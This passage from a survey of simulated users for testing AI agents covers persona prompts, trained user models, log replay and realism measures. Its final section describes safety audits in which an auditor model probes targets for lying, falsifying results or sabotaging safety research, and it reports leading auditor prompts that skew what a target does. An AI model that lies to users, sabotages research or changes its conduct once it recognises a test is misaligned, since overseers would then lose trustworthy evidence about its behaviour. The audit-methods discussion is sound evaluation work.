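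GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both the user and the assistant, and judged the result, with no human judges to check it. Its profiles may well highlight the same features it notices when it compares two conversations. The team removed quotations from the conversation under test so that the simulator couldn't copy them. In 150 cases this removed every example, because the user had only one conversation in the collection. The commands remained, however, and in those cases GPT-4o had derived them from the conversation that the simulator was supposed to match.

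### General advice about human behaviour

A developer might tell the simulator how people in general differ from language models, instead of describing one person. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tried this, using what they had learned from their own human participants. They prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and formality, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. GPT-5-mini played the customer in 25 airline and 25 retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

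| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Prompt with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages proposing another approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
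| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more, as instructed. It also became twice as hesitant as people, and it used fewer emotional words although it had been told to express frustration. The most serious problem for a developer is that the agent's success rate with the simulator moved further from its success rate with people.

The frustration result seems inconsistent with the Salesforce study, where the same model's frustration words increased eightfold under τ-bench's directives. A plausible reason is the wording of the instructions. A directive such as "you are angry" applies from the opening message, while frustration after errors requires the simulator to detect an error and rate it as bad enough. Zhou and colleagues call their test a small initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting must fail. Their caution is appropriate, since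 the test used only 50 tasks and one simulator.

### Profiles and the ratings people give

*SimulatorArena* reports the clearest gain from giving the simulator a profile. It tested whether assistants that people rated highly also received high ratings after talking to simulated users. It compared average ratings for 27 groups, each pairing one of nine assistants with a difficulty level or document type. When GPT-4o played the user from a plain prompt that allowed it to reason, the correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for mathematics tutoring and 0.55 for document writing. With profiles, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.70.

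In tutoring, the best profile contained only the person's habits of interaction, such as message length, how they gave feedback and whether they asked for clarification. In document writing, the full profile, which also included the person's preferences for the document, worked best. Writing style alone, such as grammar and punctuation, had little effect on either task. Assistants seem to cope better with typos than with a user who says very little, which would also help explain why the style profiles in *RealUserSim* changed the agent's success so unevenly.

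Message length accounts for part of the gain. Students in the tutoring conversations wrote 15.5 words per message on average, while the plainly prompted simulator wrote 89.5. The best profile brought that down to 23.5, and giving the simulator only a range of lengths brought it down to 21.4. But as the profiles grew longer, the simulator followed fewer of the interaction habits they listed, so adding more traits to a simulated customer may make the simulator less likely to show the ones that matter.

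### When a profile contains the future

The *SimulatorArena* profiles have a weakness because GPT-4o extracted each one from a finished conversation, which reflects what the assistant did as well as what the person is like. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this affects a test. Suppose a log shows a customer who ended up angry because the old agent was useless. If the simulator's prompt includes the label "easily frustrated", even an excellent new agent will face an angry customer.

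A small example shows the size of the error. A shop's agent can recommend item 0, which customers buy 20 per cent of the time, or item 1, which they buy 80 per cent of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a sale. The developer labels the logs by whether the customer bought, and trains a simulator to act out those labels in the proportions that occurred. A new agent always recommends item 1. Real customers would buy 80 per cent of the time, but simulated customers still buy 50 per cent of the time, because the label determines whether they buy before the agent speaks.

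In general, with *z* for the label, *h* for the conversation so far, *u* for the user's latest message and *a* for the agent's reply, each turn multiplies the probability of a simulated conversation by

P(z | h, u) / P(z | h, u, a)

where both probabilities describe conversations with the old agent. In the shop the factor for a sale after item 1 is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 80 per cent gives the wrong answer of 50. If the label describes something fixed before the conversation, such as how well the customer knows computers, the agent's reply tells us nothing more about it. The two probabilities are then equal, the factor is 1 and the error disappears.

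Experiments show the effect too. People in WildChat averaged 4.31 turns per conversation. A simulator whose prompt summarised the whole conversation averaged 8.62, apparently because it kept going until everything in the summary had happened. A length limit reduced the average to 4.45 turns, but 38.2 per cent of the simulator's conversations then contained highly detailed requests, against 11.5 per cent for people. A simulator trained to write down the user's state before each message, using only the conversation up to that point, did better. It averaged 4.78 turns, with highly detailed requests in 21.1 per cent of its conversations, but it still went back to refine a request less often than people did.

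A safe profile of Dana, the customer with the leaking kettle, would therefore include that she has little patience and has never asked for a refund online, but not that she gave up after the third message, even if she did so in the logged conversation.

### A model trained to be the user

All the simulators so far, except the last one, are assistant models playing a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b to write the user's side of a conversation. They started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant. They trained it on 343,951 WildChat conversations to produce the user's next message, or a signal that the user has left, given the conversation so far and a short statement of what the user wanted.

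They had to decide how much that statement should contain. Without it, the model was hard to steer towards a particular task. When it held everything the user would say, the model "simply parrots information from the intent". They settled on a general objective without the details. This is a stricter version of minimal context than a customer-service test could use, because it leaves out even the facts.

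To see the effect on an assistant, the team ran ten conversations for each of 65 mathematics and programming tasks, always with GPT-4o as the assistant.

| | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM-8b as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score | 74.6 | 57.4 |
| Share of the task's information the user revealed | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Rate of repeating required information | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Rate of adding demands not in the task | 1.1% | 43.8% |
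| Typical range of turns | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |

Naous and colleagues interpret the 17-point drop as a more realistic estimate of the assistant's ability. Some of it probably is, since real users do repeat themselves and vary their pace. But this simulated user also left out more of the task and invented requirements, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands. An assistant can't be expected to solve a problem without the necessary facts. The table alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from missing information and how much from awkward phrasing, and only the effect of awkward phrasing helps a developer evaluate the assistant.

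UserLM-8b was much better than GPT-4o at staying in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. UserLM-8b kept acting like someone who didn't know the answer in 94 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in only 39 per cent, and otherwise tried to answer its own question.

UserLM-8b lost this advantage on τ-bench, scoring 62.0 on the index in the Carnegie Mellon comparison, against 71.2 for GPT-4o. It used 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that such models struggle with complicated role-play. This fits UserLM-8b's training, because it learned to work from a single general sentence, while a τ-bench brief contains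 names, codes, preferences and fallback plans. A larger model might cope better, since Naous and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model beat a 1-billion-parameter one on every measure of behaviour.

### Facts that the agent has to earn

A simulator can hold a great deal of information without making the test easy, provided that something controls when it reveals that information. The most thoroughly specified control is the set of gates that Liu and colleagues built for testing chatbots that offer emotional company. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that uses their simulator, gives the example of a woman who is afraid of her coming wedding. Near the surface she has practical reasons for choosing her fiancé. Deeper down she expects to lose control of her life. If the chatbot replies that the marriage looks to her like giving up her own say, she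 confides more. If it tells her that the fear is normal and that she should talk to her fiancé, which sounds warmer, she answers "mm" and the gate closes. The chatbot sees only her age, her gender and a summary of her history.

This depends on a number from 0 to 4, which the software updates after every reply. At 0 or 1 the simulated person may mention only surface matters, at 2 or 3 feelings, and at 4 the deepest vulnerabilities. Accurately reflecting a feeling raises the level to 2. Continuing to do so can raise it to 3, but only from 2, and responding well to a confidence can raise it to 4, but only from 3. Judging or lecturing lowers the level by one. A bland reply drops it to 1 wherever it stood, so at level 4 a platitude lowers it more than a lecture does, although only the lecture makes the person guarded.

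When the team trained the simulator without the gate information, chatbots moved by up to three places in the ranking of 12, compared with at most one place in a rerun with a new random seed. Replacing the trained simulator with GPT-5.1 and a prompt moved chatbots by no more than two places, but it raised every chatbot's score by 0.521 points. Anyone who checked only the ranking would have approved the substitute, even though its scores can't be compared directly with those from the trained simulator.

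The experiment also shows that the same prompt text can affect one simulator and not another. Deleting the gate information from the prompt did not detectably change the fully trained simulator's behaviour, because it had learned when to confide. GPT-5.3, which relied on the prompt alone, lost about two fifths of the behaviour when the same text was deleted.

It is less certain that real people confide according to these rules. In 999 real conversations, people raised deep matters more often after a gate had opened, but the gates did not predict how deep a person eventually went. Raters shown one message from a real person and one from the simulator mistook the simulator's for the real one 37.8 per cent of the time, so they could often tell the two apart. All five raters belonged to the research team, and the conversations were in Chinese.

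Simulated users in support conversations need a simpler rule for revealing information. The agent only has to ask for Dana to say that the kettle leaks, even if she doesn't trust the agent yet. *CARE* and *iPrefBench* use the same rule.

### What the agent's wording does to the simulator

The simulator's context also includes the conversation history, half of which comes from the agent. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* tested how much this matters. The simulated traveller received a plan, averaging about 929 words, to book a hotel for Monday, or failing that Tuesday or Wednesday, then the six o'clock train, or failing that the seven o'clock, and so on through taxis and restaurants. Scripted software decided which bookings succeeded. A run counted as a success only if the traveller made every request in the right order with the right details.

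The first test kept the traveller (the model Qwen3 235B) and the plans the same, and changed only how the assistant worded its replies. A second test repeated this with a traveller that wrote private notes before each message, recording the current task, the options it had tried, the options left and the next step.

| How the assistant replied | Traveller with the plan only | Traveller that also kept notes |
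|---|---|---|
| Named the task and whether it had succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Reported only success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Repeated the details of the attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Listed every option tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Repeated the details and suggested alternatives | 90.0% | 93.4% |

An assistant that repeats the details of each attempt keeps track of them for the simulated traveller. In a benchmark, two equally able agents could then get different scores because one writes fuller confirmations. Some of that difference might be deserved, because people also find full confirmations helpful. But a person who loses track can scroll up or check a list on the desk, whereas the simulated traveller lost its place even though it could read the whole conversation.

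The notes contain nothing that the traveller didn't already have. They helped because they made the model work out where it had got to before it wrote. Other ways of reminding it worked less well. With the assistant that reported only success or failure, repeating the entire plan before every message lowered the success rate from 72.6 to 64.2 per cent, while a running summary in free text raised it to 80.0. A structured list of tried and untried options, without the reasoning, lowered it to 35.0. The list didn't record whether the last attempt had worked, so in 252 of 500 runs the traveller booked a taxi and then went on asking for the remaining models of car. The full notes lowered the success rate of a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, from 25.2 to 16.8 per cent.

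This study measures how well simulated users follow a plan. It makes no claim that they resemble real people, who change their minds and go back to earlier steps. A developer testing whether an agent handles the third fallback correctly needs a simulator that follows the plan, because a simulated traveller who skips from Monday to Friday never reaches that fallback.

### Where the results conflict

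Descriptions of behaviour seem to help in some of these experiments and do harm in others. *SimulatorArena* and *RealUserSim* used records of individual people, and the likeness improved. The Carnegie Mellon prompt listed ways in which people in general differ from models, and the result got worse. Part of the explanation may be that an average across many people doesn't describe any one of them. If 6 per cent of people's messages express uncertainty, that doesn't mean every customer is slightly uncertain, and the instruction "express uncertainty" doesn't specify how often to do it. Zhu and colleagues report that commands without examples led to caricature, and that examples from the person's own messages kept each habit in proportion. The studies also measured different things. Neither of the two that favoured profiles checked whether an agent's success rate moved closer to its success rate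 with people, the measure on which the Carnegie Mellon prompt did most damage. Until someone tests profiles of real people on that measure, developers have little reason to expect an accurate success rate from them.

A second conflict is between resembling a person and carrying out the task. The hesitant customer who agreed to cancel and UserLM-8b, which invented demands, had a more human manner but were less reliable as tests. The traveller with the notes was more reliable but less human in manner. I don't expect one prompt to serve both purposes.

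A team might reasonably keep two simulated customers, an orderly one to compare versions of an agent and a messier one to look for faults.

Tennenholtz and colleagues challenge minimal context most directly, by giving the simulator the agent's own instructions. They collected conversations in which people shopped for shoes with assistants of different styles, trained simulated shoppers on nine of the assistants, and tested them on four others. With an assistant whose instructions made it extremely brief, people wrote 11.7 words per message. A simulated shopper trained in the usual way, with labels from finished conversations, wrote 25.4. One that tracked the shopper's state turn by turn wrote 14.1, and one that also read the assistant's system prompt wrote 11.8. The share of conversations with negative sentiment was 11.9 per cent for people, 26.8 per cent for the usual method and 12.2 per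 cent for the shopper that had read the prompt.

Reading the agent's instructions did not make the simulator less like a person, although the argument from information asymmetry implies that it should have. Two features of the experiment explain why. First, the simulator read the instructions during training, alongside records of how real people had responded to assistants with such instructions, so it could learn how an assistant's brevity affects a shopper's messages. A prompted simulator has no such records and can only use the instructions as information. Second, the instructions described a manner of speaking and contained no refund limit or correct outcome that the shopper could give away. The experiment measured word counts and sentiment, which would not have shown such a leak.

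None of these experiments gave a τ-bench customer the agent's policy and measured how much the score rose. The closest direct evidence that leaked answers inflate results is still the 2024 film-recommendation study, in which the simulator sometimes named the film. The experiments here support a narrower rule about the rest of the prompt. A test can improve when the simulator is given a fact the customer would know, a habit with an example of how strongly to show it, or a record of what has already happened. A bare emotional label or a summary of how the conversation ended tends to distort the test.

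## Simulated users checked against records of deployed systems

People who play customers in an experiment have nothing to return and no money at stake. A company whose agent is already in use has records of conversations with real customers, which it can turn into tests. In the usual method, called replay, a language model reads a finished conversation and writes a profile of the user, a simulator plays that user with a new agent, and the developer compares the result with the record.

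A new agent behaves differently from the old one, so the recorded messages soon stop fitting the conversation, as they do in a scripted test. If Dana wrote "I already told you, it leaks" because the old agent had asked twice, nobody knows what she would have written to an agent that asked once. So the record can't supply a correct next message after the opening one. It shows what she wanted and how she reacted to one agent, and the developer has to judge from that whether the simulated Dana behaves like the real one.

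*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), from UCLA and Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how people judge them, describes a typical setup. The records come from people who used an agent to build things such as web apps, games or posters. A model extracts a profile containing what the person wanted made, the constraints, the person's manner and what would count as finished. The replay starts with the person's real opening message and files. After that, the simulator reads the profile, the new conversation and the files the new agent has produced, then either writes the next message or stops, with a limit of 30 messages.

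### When a recorded complaint still applies

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) stores the user's reasons instead of their messages, so that the simulator can write a next message when the record doesn't contain one. For each thing a programmer wanted, it records what led the programmer to ask for it and what the agent's work had to satisfy. After every turn by the new coding agent, a language model checks which of these conditions hold, and the simulator writes its message accordingly. If the real user complained that the agent had committed code too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

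The simulator from *SWE-Together* works from a list of the real user's later messages, with a note on when to send each one. When a new agent left the recorded path, this simulator often had nothing suitable to send, so it accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. This happened at least once in 96.1 per cent of its replays, compared with 5.6 per cent with *SWE-WhatIf*.

Kim and colleagues also found a way to test a simulator without knowing the right next message. They replayed 89 real sessions with two versions of the same agent. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other had instructions to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should be easier for the second agent to satisfy. The score for a replay is

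s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and the two n's are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five and the simulated user two, the agent's score doubles.

With *SWE-WhatIf* as the user, the careful agent won on 52 tasks and lost on 23. With the three other simulators, its win rate was 51 to 56 per cent, too close to chance to show that they detected the difference. In 52.2 per cent of *SWE-WhatIf*'s replays, however, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user never requested, such as another run of the checks.

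Sixteen programmers then read replays of their own sessions with three agents. Fourteen changed their rankings of the agents, and ten changed their first choice. This shows that people find replays persuasive, but nobody checked whether the new rankings were better.

### Ten simulators spoiled on purpose

Developers who publish a simulator usually also publish a score for its realism. The UCLA and Arena team tested whether such scores detect flaws in a simulator. They damaged a working simulator in ten different ways, then replayed the same sessions with the same agents using the damaged and undamaged versions. They counted the damage as detected by a set of measures if at least one of those measures reliably fell.

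The team tried this on the measures from *SimulatorArena*, *VISTA* and *SWE-Together*, which they adapted to their own data.

| What the damaged simulator does | *SimulatorArena* | *VISTA* | *SWE-Together* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent and excuses its mistakes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the new agent does, because the old one annoyed the user | Caught | Caught | Caught |
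| Approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stops after about half as many messages as the real user | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Front-loads every requirement into its first two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Pursues a changed goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Forgets every constraint not in the opening message | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
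| Helps the agent debug | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Switches language after the opening message | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Number caught | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Missing the biased user matters most to anyone who compares agents, because that user changed which agent came out ahead. The measures did even worse with users who approved broken work. When the team combined each set's measures into a single score, groups of replays in which every user approved broken work scored higher than the undamaged groups in practically every comparison. This is partly because the measure adapted from *SWE-Together* counts fewer corrections as better, and a user who approves everything makes none.

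Zhou and colleagues then built their own set of measures at three levels. At the level of ranking, a language model labels each of the user's reactions to an agent, and the agent's score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions and stops

The team ranks the agents by this score and compares the ranking with one from real users. They also compare simulated and real users as groups, for instance in how often each group reports bugs or asks for changes. In each conversation, they check whether the simulated user kept the original goal, constraints and manner.

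This set detected all ten kinds of damage, but the same people designed the damage and the measures, and having many measures makes it more likely that at least one will fall. Some of the detected differences were also small. The measure that detected early stopping favoured the undamaged replay in only 56 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. The population measures scored the shortened conversations as more realistic, because the undamaged simulator talked for longer than real people do.

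None of the measures is much use for sorting individual replays. In a test that pooled five of the ten kinds of damage, even with the best measure, a cut-off that let through only 5 per cent of the damaged replays also rejected 90 per cent of the undamaged ones. Reading the conversations by hand would not have solved the problem either. Two human raters, shown a damaged and an undamaged replay side by side, identified the damaged one 56 per cent of the time, counting "unsure" as half correct. For the user who favoured one agent, the figure was 53 per cent.

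### What "realistic" can mean

The team used its measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, in which 348 people wrote in 23 languages. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and the last column is the geometric mean of the other three.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Single conversation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| *SimulatorArena*, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
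| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| *τ²-Bench*, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to play users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best on every measure. MIMESIS-9B resembled real users as a group better than two of the profile-based simulators did, but it was the worst at ranking agents and at imitating a particular person.

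The ranking column indicates whether simulated users would rank several agents in the same order as people, which the τ-bench comparisons with paid participants could not show. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine agents, the *SimulatorArena* simulator ranked about 30 the same way as real users, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 ranked about 26 the same way. The real users' ranking came from roughly 1,000 other sessions per agent. However, the same language model labelled the real and the simulated reactions, so if it misreads some kinds of reaction, it will misread them in both sets and the agreement will look better than it is.

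Individual replays show why the ranking goes wrong. One real user wanted a YouTube channel with a name, a logo and a banner. In one replay the agent delivered the two image files, and in the other it supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". The real user had chosen a channel about alternate history, but in another replay the simulated user chose one about the mysteries of the internet and had a logo made for it. This conversation got full marks on both *VISTA*'s measure of goal consistency and *SWE-Together*'s measure of intent, because the simulated user was still setting up a channel.

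A claim that a simulator is realistic is hard to use unless its makers specify what they compared. They should also have shown that the realism score drops when someone deliberately makes the simulator worse in a way that matters to the team using it. A team choosing between two agents needs a score that drops when simulated users praise both equally, while a team testing whether its agent asks good questions needs one that drops when simulated users give all their information at the start.

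### Comparing whole distributions

Some researchers compare only overall patterns, because checking thousands of replays one by one is laborious. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-1M, in 16 domains from nutrition to job applications. They reduced each conversation to a single task, such as writing a CV for an accounts assistant, and had seven simulated users pursue the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. They then compared the real and simulated conversations on eight properties, including length, feedback, emotion and what users revealed about themselves.

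For categorical properties, the comparison used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares. If 20 per cent of real messages contain feedback and 50 per cent of simulated messages do, the distance is 30 points.

| User | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
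| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told it is a human user | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a persona to suit the task | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, told it is a human user | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, with a persona to suit the task | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted simulators praised the chatbot more than people did and told it more about their relatives, their past and their plans. Giving them a fitting persona, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes, made them reveal still more. This extra context was realistic and, unlike the extra context in the film-recommendation study, did not give away the answer. But the simulators recited their personas, so a chatbot that never asks about a user's circumstances will do well with them.

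UserLM-8b was much closer to people, but it had trained on WildChat, the source of some of the real conversations. It also left out things that job applicants do mention, such as past clients and colleagues, perhaps because its one-line task didn't include any. The people in the logs had been talking to other chatbots, so some of the difference between them and the simulators may come from what GPT-4o-mini wrote.

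### Taking frequencies from the logs

Logs can also be used to set how common each user behaviour is in a simulator, without replaying any particular person. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with logs from the Chinese company Tencent. Of 20,859 sessions between developers and an internal coding assistant, it kept the 13,530 in which the code changed. A language model then labelled how each developer first described the bug and whether they suggested a cause.

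| Opening message | No cause suggested | Correct cause | Mistaken cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear description of the problem | 53.0% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Vague description | 22.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the sessions opened with a vague message, and in about three quarters the developer suggested no cause. Wu and colleagues also measured how vagueness and guessing changed from one message to the next. Before each test they draw a sequence, for example vague, then clear with a mistaken guess, then clear with no guess, so that every agent is tested with the same simulated user. A separate list, also prepared in advance, limits what the user may reveal. The simulator answers the agent's questions first and otherwise reports the most serious fault that a user could see.

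Many benchmarks simulate a developer who describes every problem clearly and guesses the cause correctly. Only 0.72 per cent of the real sessions contained five such messages in a row, or 2.81 per cent of the sessions long enough to contain five messages.

The team measured the effect with 50 bugs and a limit of five turns. An agent that fixes the bug in turn k scores (6 − k)/5, so a fix in the second turn scores 0.8. Turns without a code change count as half. GPT-6-Astra averaged 0.656 with the ideal developer and 0.580 with the realistic one, and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash averaged 0.628 and 0.562. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.020 lower with the realistic developer, and Kimi-K3 scored slightly higher. With 50 tasks, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but an ideal user seems to help some agents more than others and can therefore change their ranking.

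The labels are less certain than the decimals suggest, because people checked only ten sessions in each category. They did agree with the model every time. A real developer may also turn vague because the agent's last reply was confusing, but *UserSWE* draws the sequence of clear and vague messages in advance, so the agent's replies don't affect it.

### Customers who decide not to buy

All these comparisons involve people who wanted the agent to do something. A sales agent's customers may not want anything, and the agent's job is to influence whether they do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes communicative fidelity, whether a simulator writes like a person, from decision fidelity, whether it makes decisions like one. Conversations with paid participants can't be used to test decision fidelity, because the researcher has told the participants what they want.

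Chen's records come from a matchmaking company in China, whose AI agent sells the service to parents looking for a spouse for their adult child. They cover 2,790 conversations, in 793 of which the parent paid. For the main test, Chen took 374 conversations, about half of which ended in a payment, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, the simulator received the real conversation so far and the parent's background, and wrote the parent's next message. Another model rated both the simulated message and the real one as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). The bias is the simulated level minus the real one.

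| Simulator | Bias, people who did not buy | Bias, people who bought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with the parent's background | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek with the parent's background | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.33 |
| Claude, also told that it could lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.29 |

The ordinary simulator showed too much interest in buying, mostly when it stood in for parents who never paid. For these parents, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones, while the share considering a purchase was 21.9 per cent in the real data and 40.1 per cent in the simulation. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Simulated non-buyers were no more likely than real ones to decide to buy. Simulated buyers were close to real ones only on average, though Chen describes them as almost exact. The share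 considering a purchase was also higher among simulated buyers, at 46.6 per cent compared with 33.7 per cent among real ones.

For a team tuning a sales agent, the most damaging result is that simulated parents were more receptive to sales pitches than real ones, so an agent that learned from these simulators would learn to pitch. After a pitch, 75.2 per cent of simulated parents were considering a purchase, compared with 45.3 per cent of real parents. After a neutral question, the two groups hardly differed.

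Chen argues that simulated non-buyers keep talking because of how language models are trained. Developers reward the models for being helpful and keeping a conversation moving, and the training data contains few examples of people who deflect, stall and stop answering. A model told to be reluctant therefore falls back on the closest behavior it has learned, which is to act like someone thinking it over. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that models from two companies made the same error, but Chen did not test it directly.

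Telling the simulator that it may be bored, impatient or evasive moved the average bias from +0.24 to −0.04 and nearly eliminated the shortage of resistance among non-buyers. But the simulator became more reluctant with every group, including when it played people who went on to pay, so the difference between the groups stayed almost the same. Chen concludes that the simulator has learned to act uninterested but can't identify which users should be uninterested.

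That conclusion holds the simulator to too high a standard. Suppose ten parents have had identical conversations so far and five of them will buy. The buyers write next that they would like to pay (level 4), and the others write "Busy" (level 0). A perfect simulator, which sees only the shared conversation, would produce each reply half the time. Its average of 2 would be two levels too low for the buyers and two too high for the rest, a difference of 4, even though its messages matched the ten parents exactly as a group. The simulator with the instruction shows the same pattern of errors, slightly too keen for non-buyers and slightly too reluctant for buyers, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen allows. The ordinary simulator's overall bias and its response to a pitch are clearer evidence of excessive interest.

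Chen's test also did not measure whether simulated parents stop replying when real ones do, because it generated a simulated message only where the real parent had written one. For parents who stopped replying, the test included only their earlier messages.

### What the logs leave out

Most collections of records leave out users who went silent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* includes only conversations in which the user pursued one task for at least four turns. *UserSWE* drops the 7,329 sessions in which no code changed, and some of those developers may have given up. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but a simulator built from such data learns only from people who stayed. The Hindustan Times article on simulated customers recommends that companies include unanswered messages, dropped calls and chats abandoned after one turn. Even then, the records would contain no text from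 someone who looked at the chat window and telephoned instead.

The article proposes checking a simulator before launch against records not used to build it, with separate checks for each language and for customers who finished and those who gave up. The most important check, it says, is whether the same agent version does better in both simulated and real conversations, across several pairs of versions. A company can make this comparison only if it has already run those versions with real customers.

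Logs also omit what the user knew but didn't write. The parents in the matchmaking study knew whether they could afford the fee and whether their child had agreed to the matchmaking, but the transcripts often didn't include this. A profile extracted from the conversation has the same gaps, so the simulator either guesses the missing details or fails to provide them when the new agent asks a good question.

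Finally, a record shows how the user behaved with the old agent. Profiles that summarise a finished conversation can carry its outcome into the new one, as Tennenholtz and colleagues' experiments showed, and the UCLA and Arena team found a subtler case in its own profiles. A user building a voice assistant had asked for accurate speech models that run on an ordinary processor. The old agent chose faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M, and the extracted profile listed both as requirements. A simulated user with this profile would be dissatisfied if a new agent picked something better, even though the real user never asked for those two models. A developer can catch this by checking whether the user or the agent first mentioned each requirement in a profile.

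## Safety audits in which a model plays the user

Serious misconduct by AI agents, such as falsifying results, is hard to find in records of ordinary use because it is rare and AI companies keep most of their records private. Researchers therefore create situations in which a model might misbehave, and they increasingly use another model, called the auditor, to do this. The model being tested is called the target.

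An audit resembles a customer-service test in that one model plays a person and another responds, but the auditor usually has to play much more than the person. To test whether the shop's agent would lie to a customer to avoid paying a refund, a researcher could have the auditor play Dana. The auditor would also invent the order records and write the result of each lookup the agent made. Its instructions would name the misconduct to look for, which is the kind of information that spoils the refund test when the simulator has it.

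Audits are the hardest case for minimal context because the model that plays the user also has to run the test. An agent can lie to save the shop money only if the truth would cost the shop money, and in most audits the auditor has to set up that situation. Dana, the simulated customer, knows nothing about a test, but the model playing her needs to know about it, so the researcher can't simply leave that information out.

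### How Petri works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced one of the leading audit tools. The researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph in plain English that describes a situation and the behaviour of interest. An auditor model then writes the target model's system prompt, defines its tools, sends messages as the user and makes up the result of every tool call. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. Afterwards a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it, by default on 36 dimensions such as whether the target deceived the user.

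In one example seed, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The seed's instructions are to name the patient's illness, avoid anything clearly implausible and give an impression of possible paranoia. The target sees only a plain system prompt and the patient's messages. Petri's transcript viewer can show the conversation from the point of view of the auditor, the target or an outside observer.

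Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool's results would be independent of any AI developer. An audit in the current version lasts up to 30 turns by default, and the auditor invents the target's tools, according to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they average over many seeds that don't aim at the behaviour in question. Comparisons between targets are more informative.

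### When the auditor gives the plan away

Early versions of Petri's auditor often asked leading questions. In one set of audits, Anthropic's researchers wanted to see whether a target that was monitoring an organisation would decide by itself to report wrongdoing. The auditor sometimes gave the target the role of an assistant instead, so the target told the user its concern and waited. The auditor, playing the user, then asked something like "Are there any authorities that should know?" If the target went on to contact the authorities, it was acting on the auditor's suggestion.

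The UK AI Security Institute ran into a subtler version of the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research, with ordinary research tasks for comparison. One of the ordinary tasks was to improve a model's performance in mathematics. The auditor had been instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes changed this task to teaching a model to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, which targets sometimes refused to help with. For a set of ordinary tasks, the team removed the instruction to look for misalignment.

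In the refund test, a leak makes the agent look better than it is. In an audit, a leak can make the target look either worse or better than it is. A hint may lead the target into misconduct it would not have started itself, or it may reveal the test and make the target behave better than it would with a real user.

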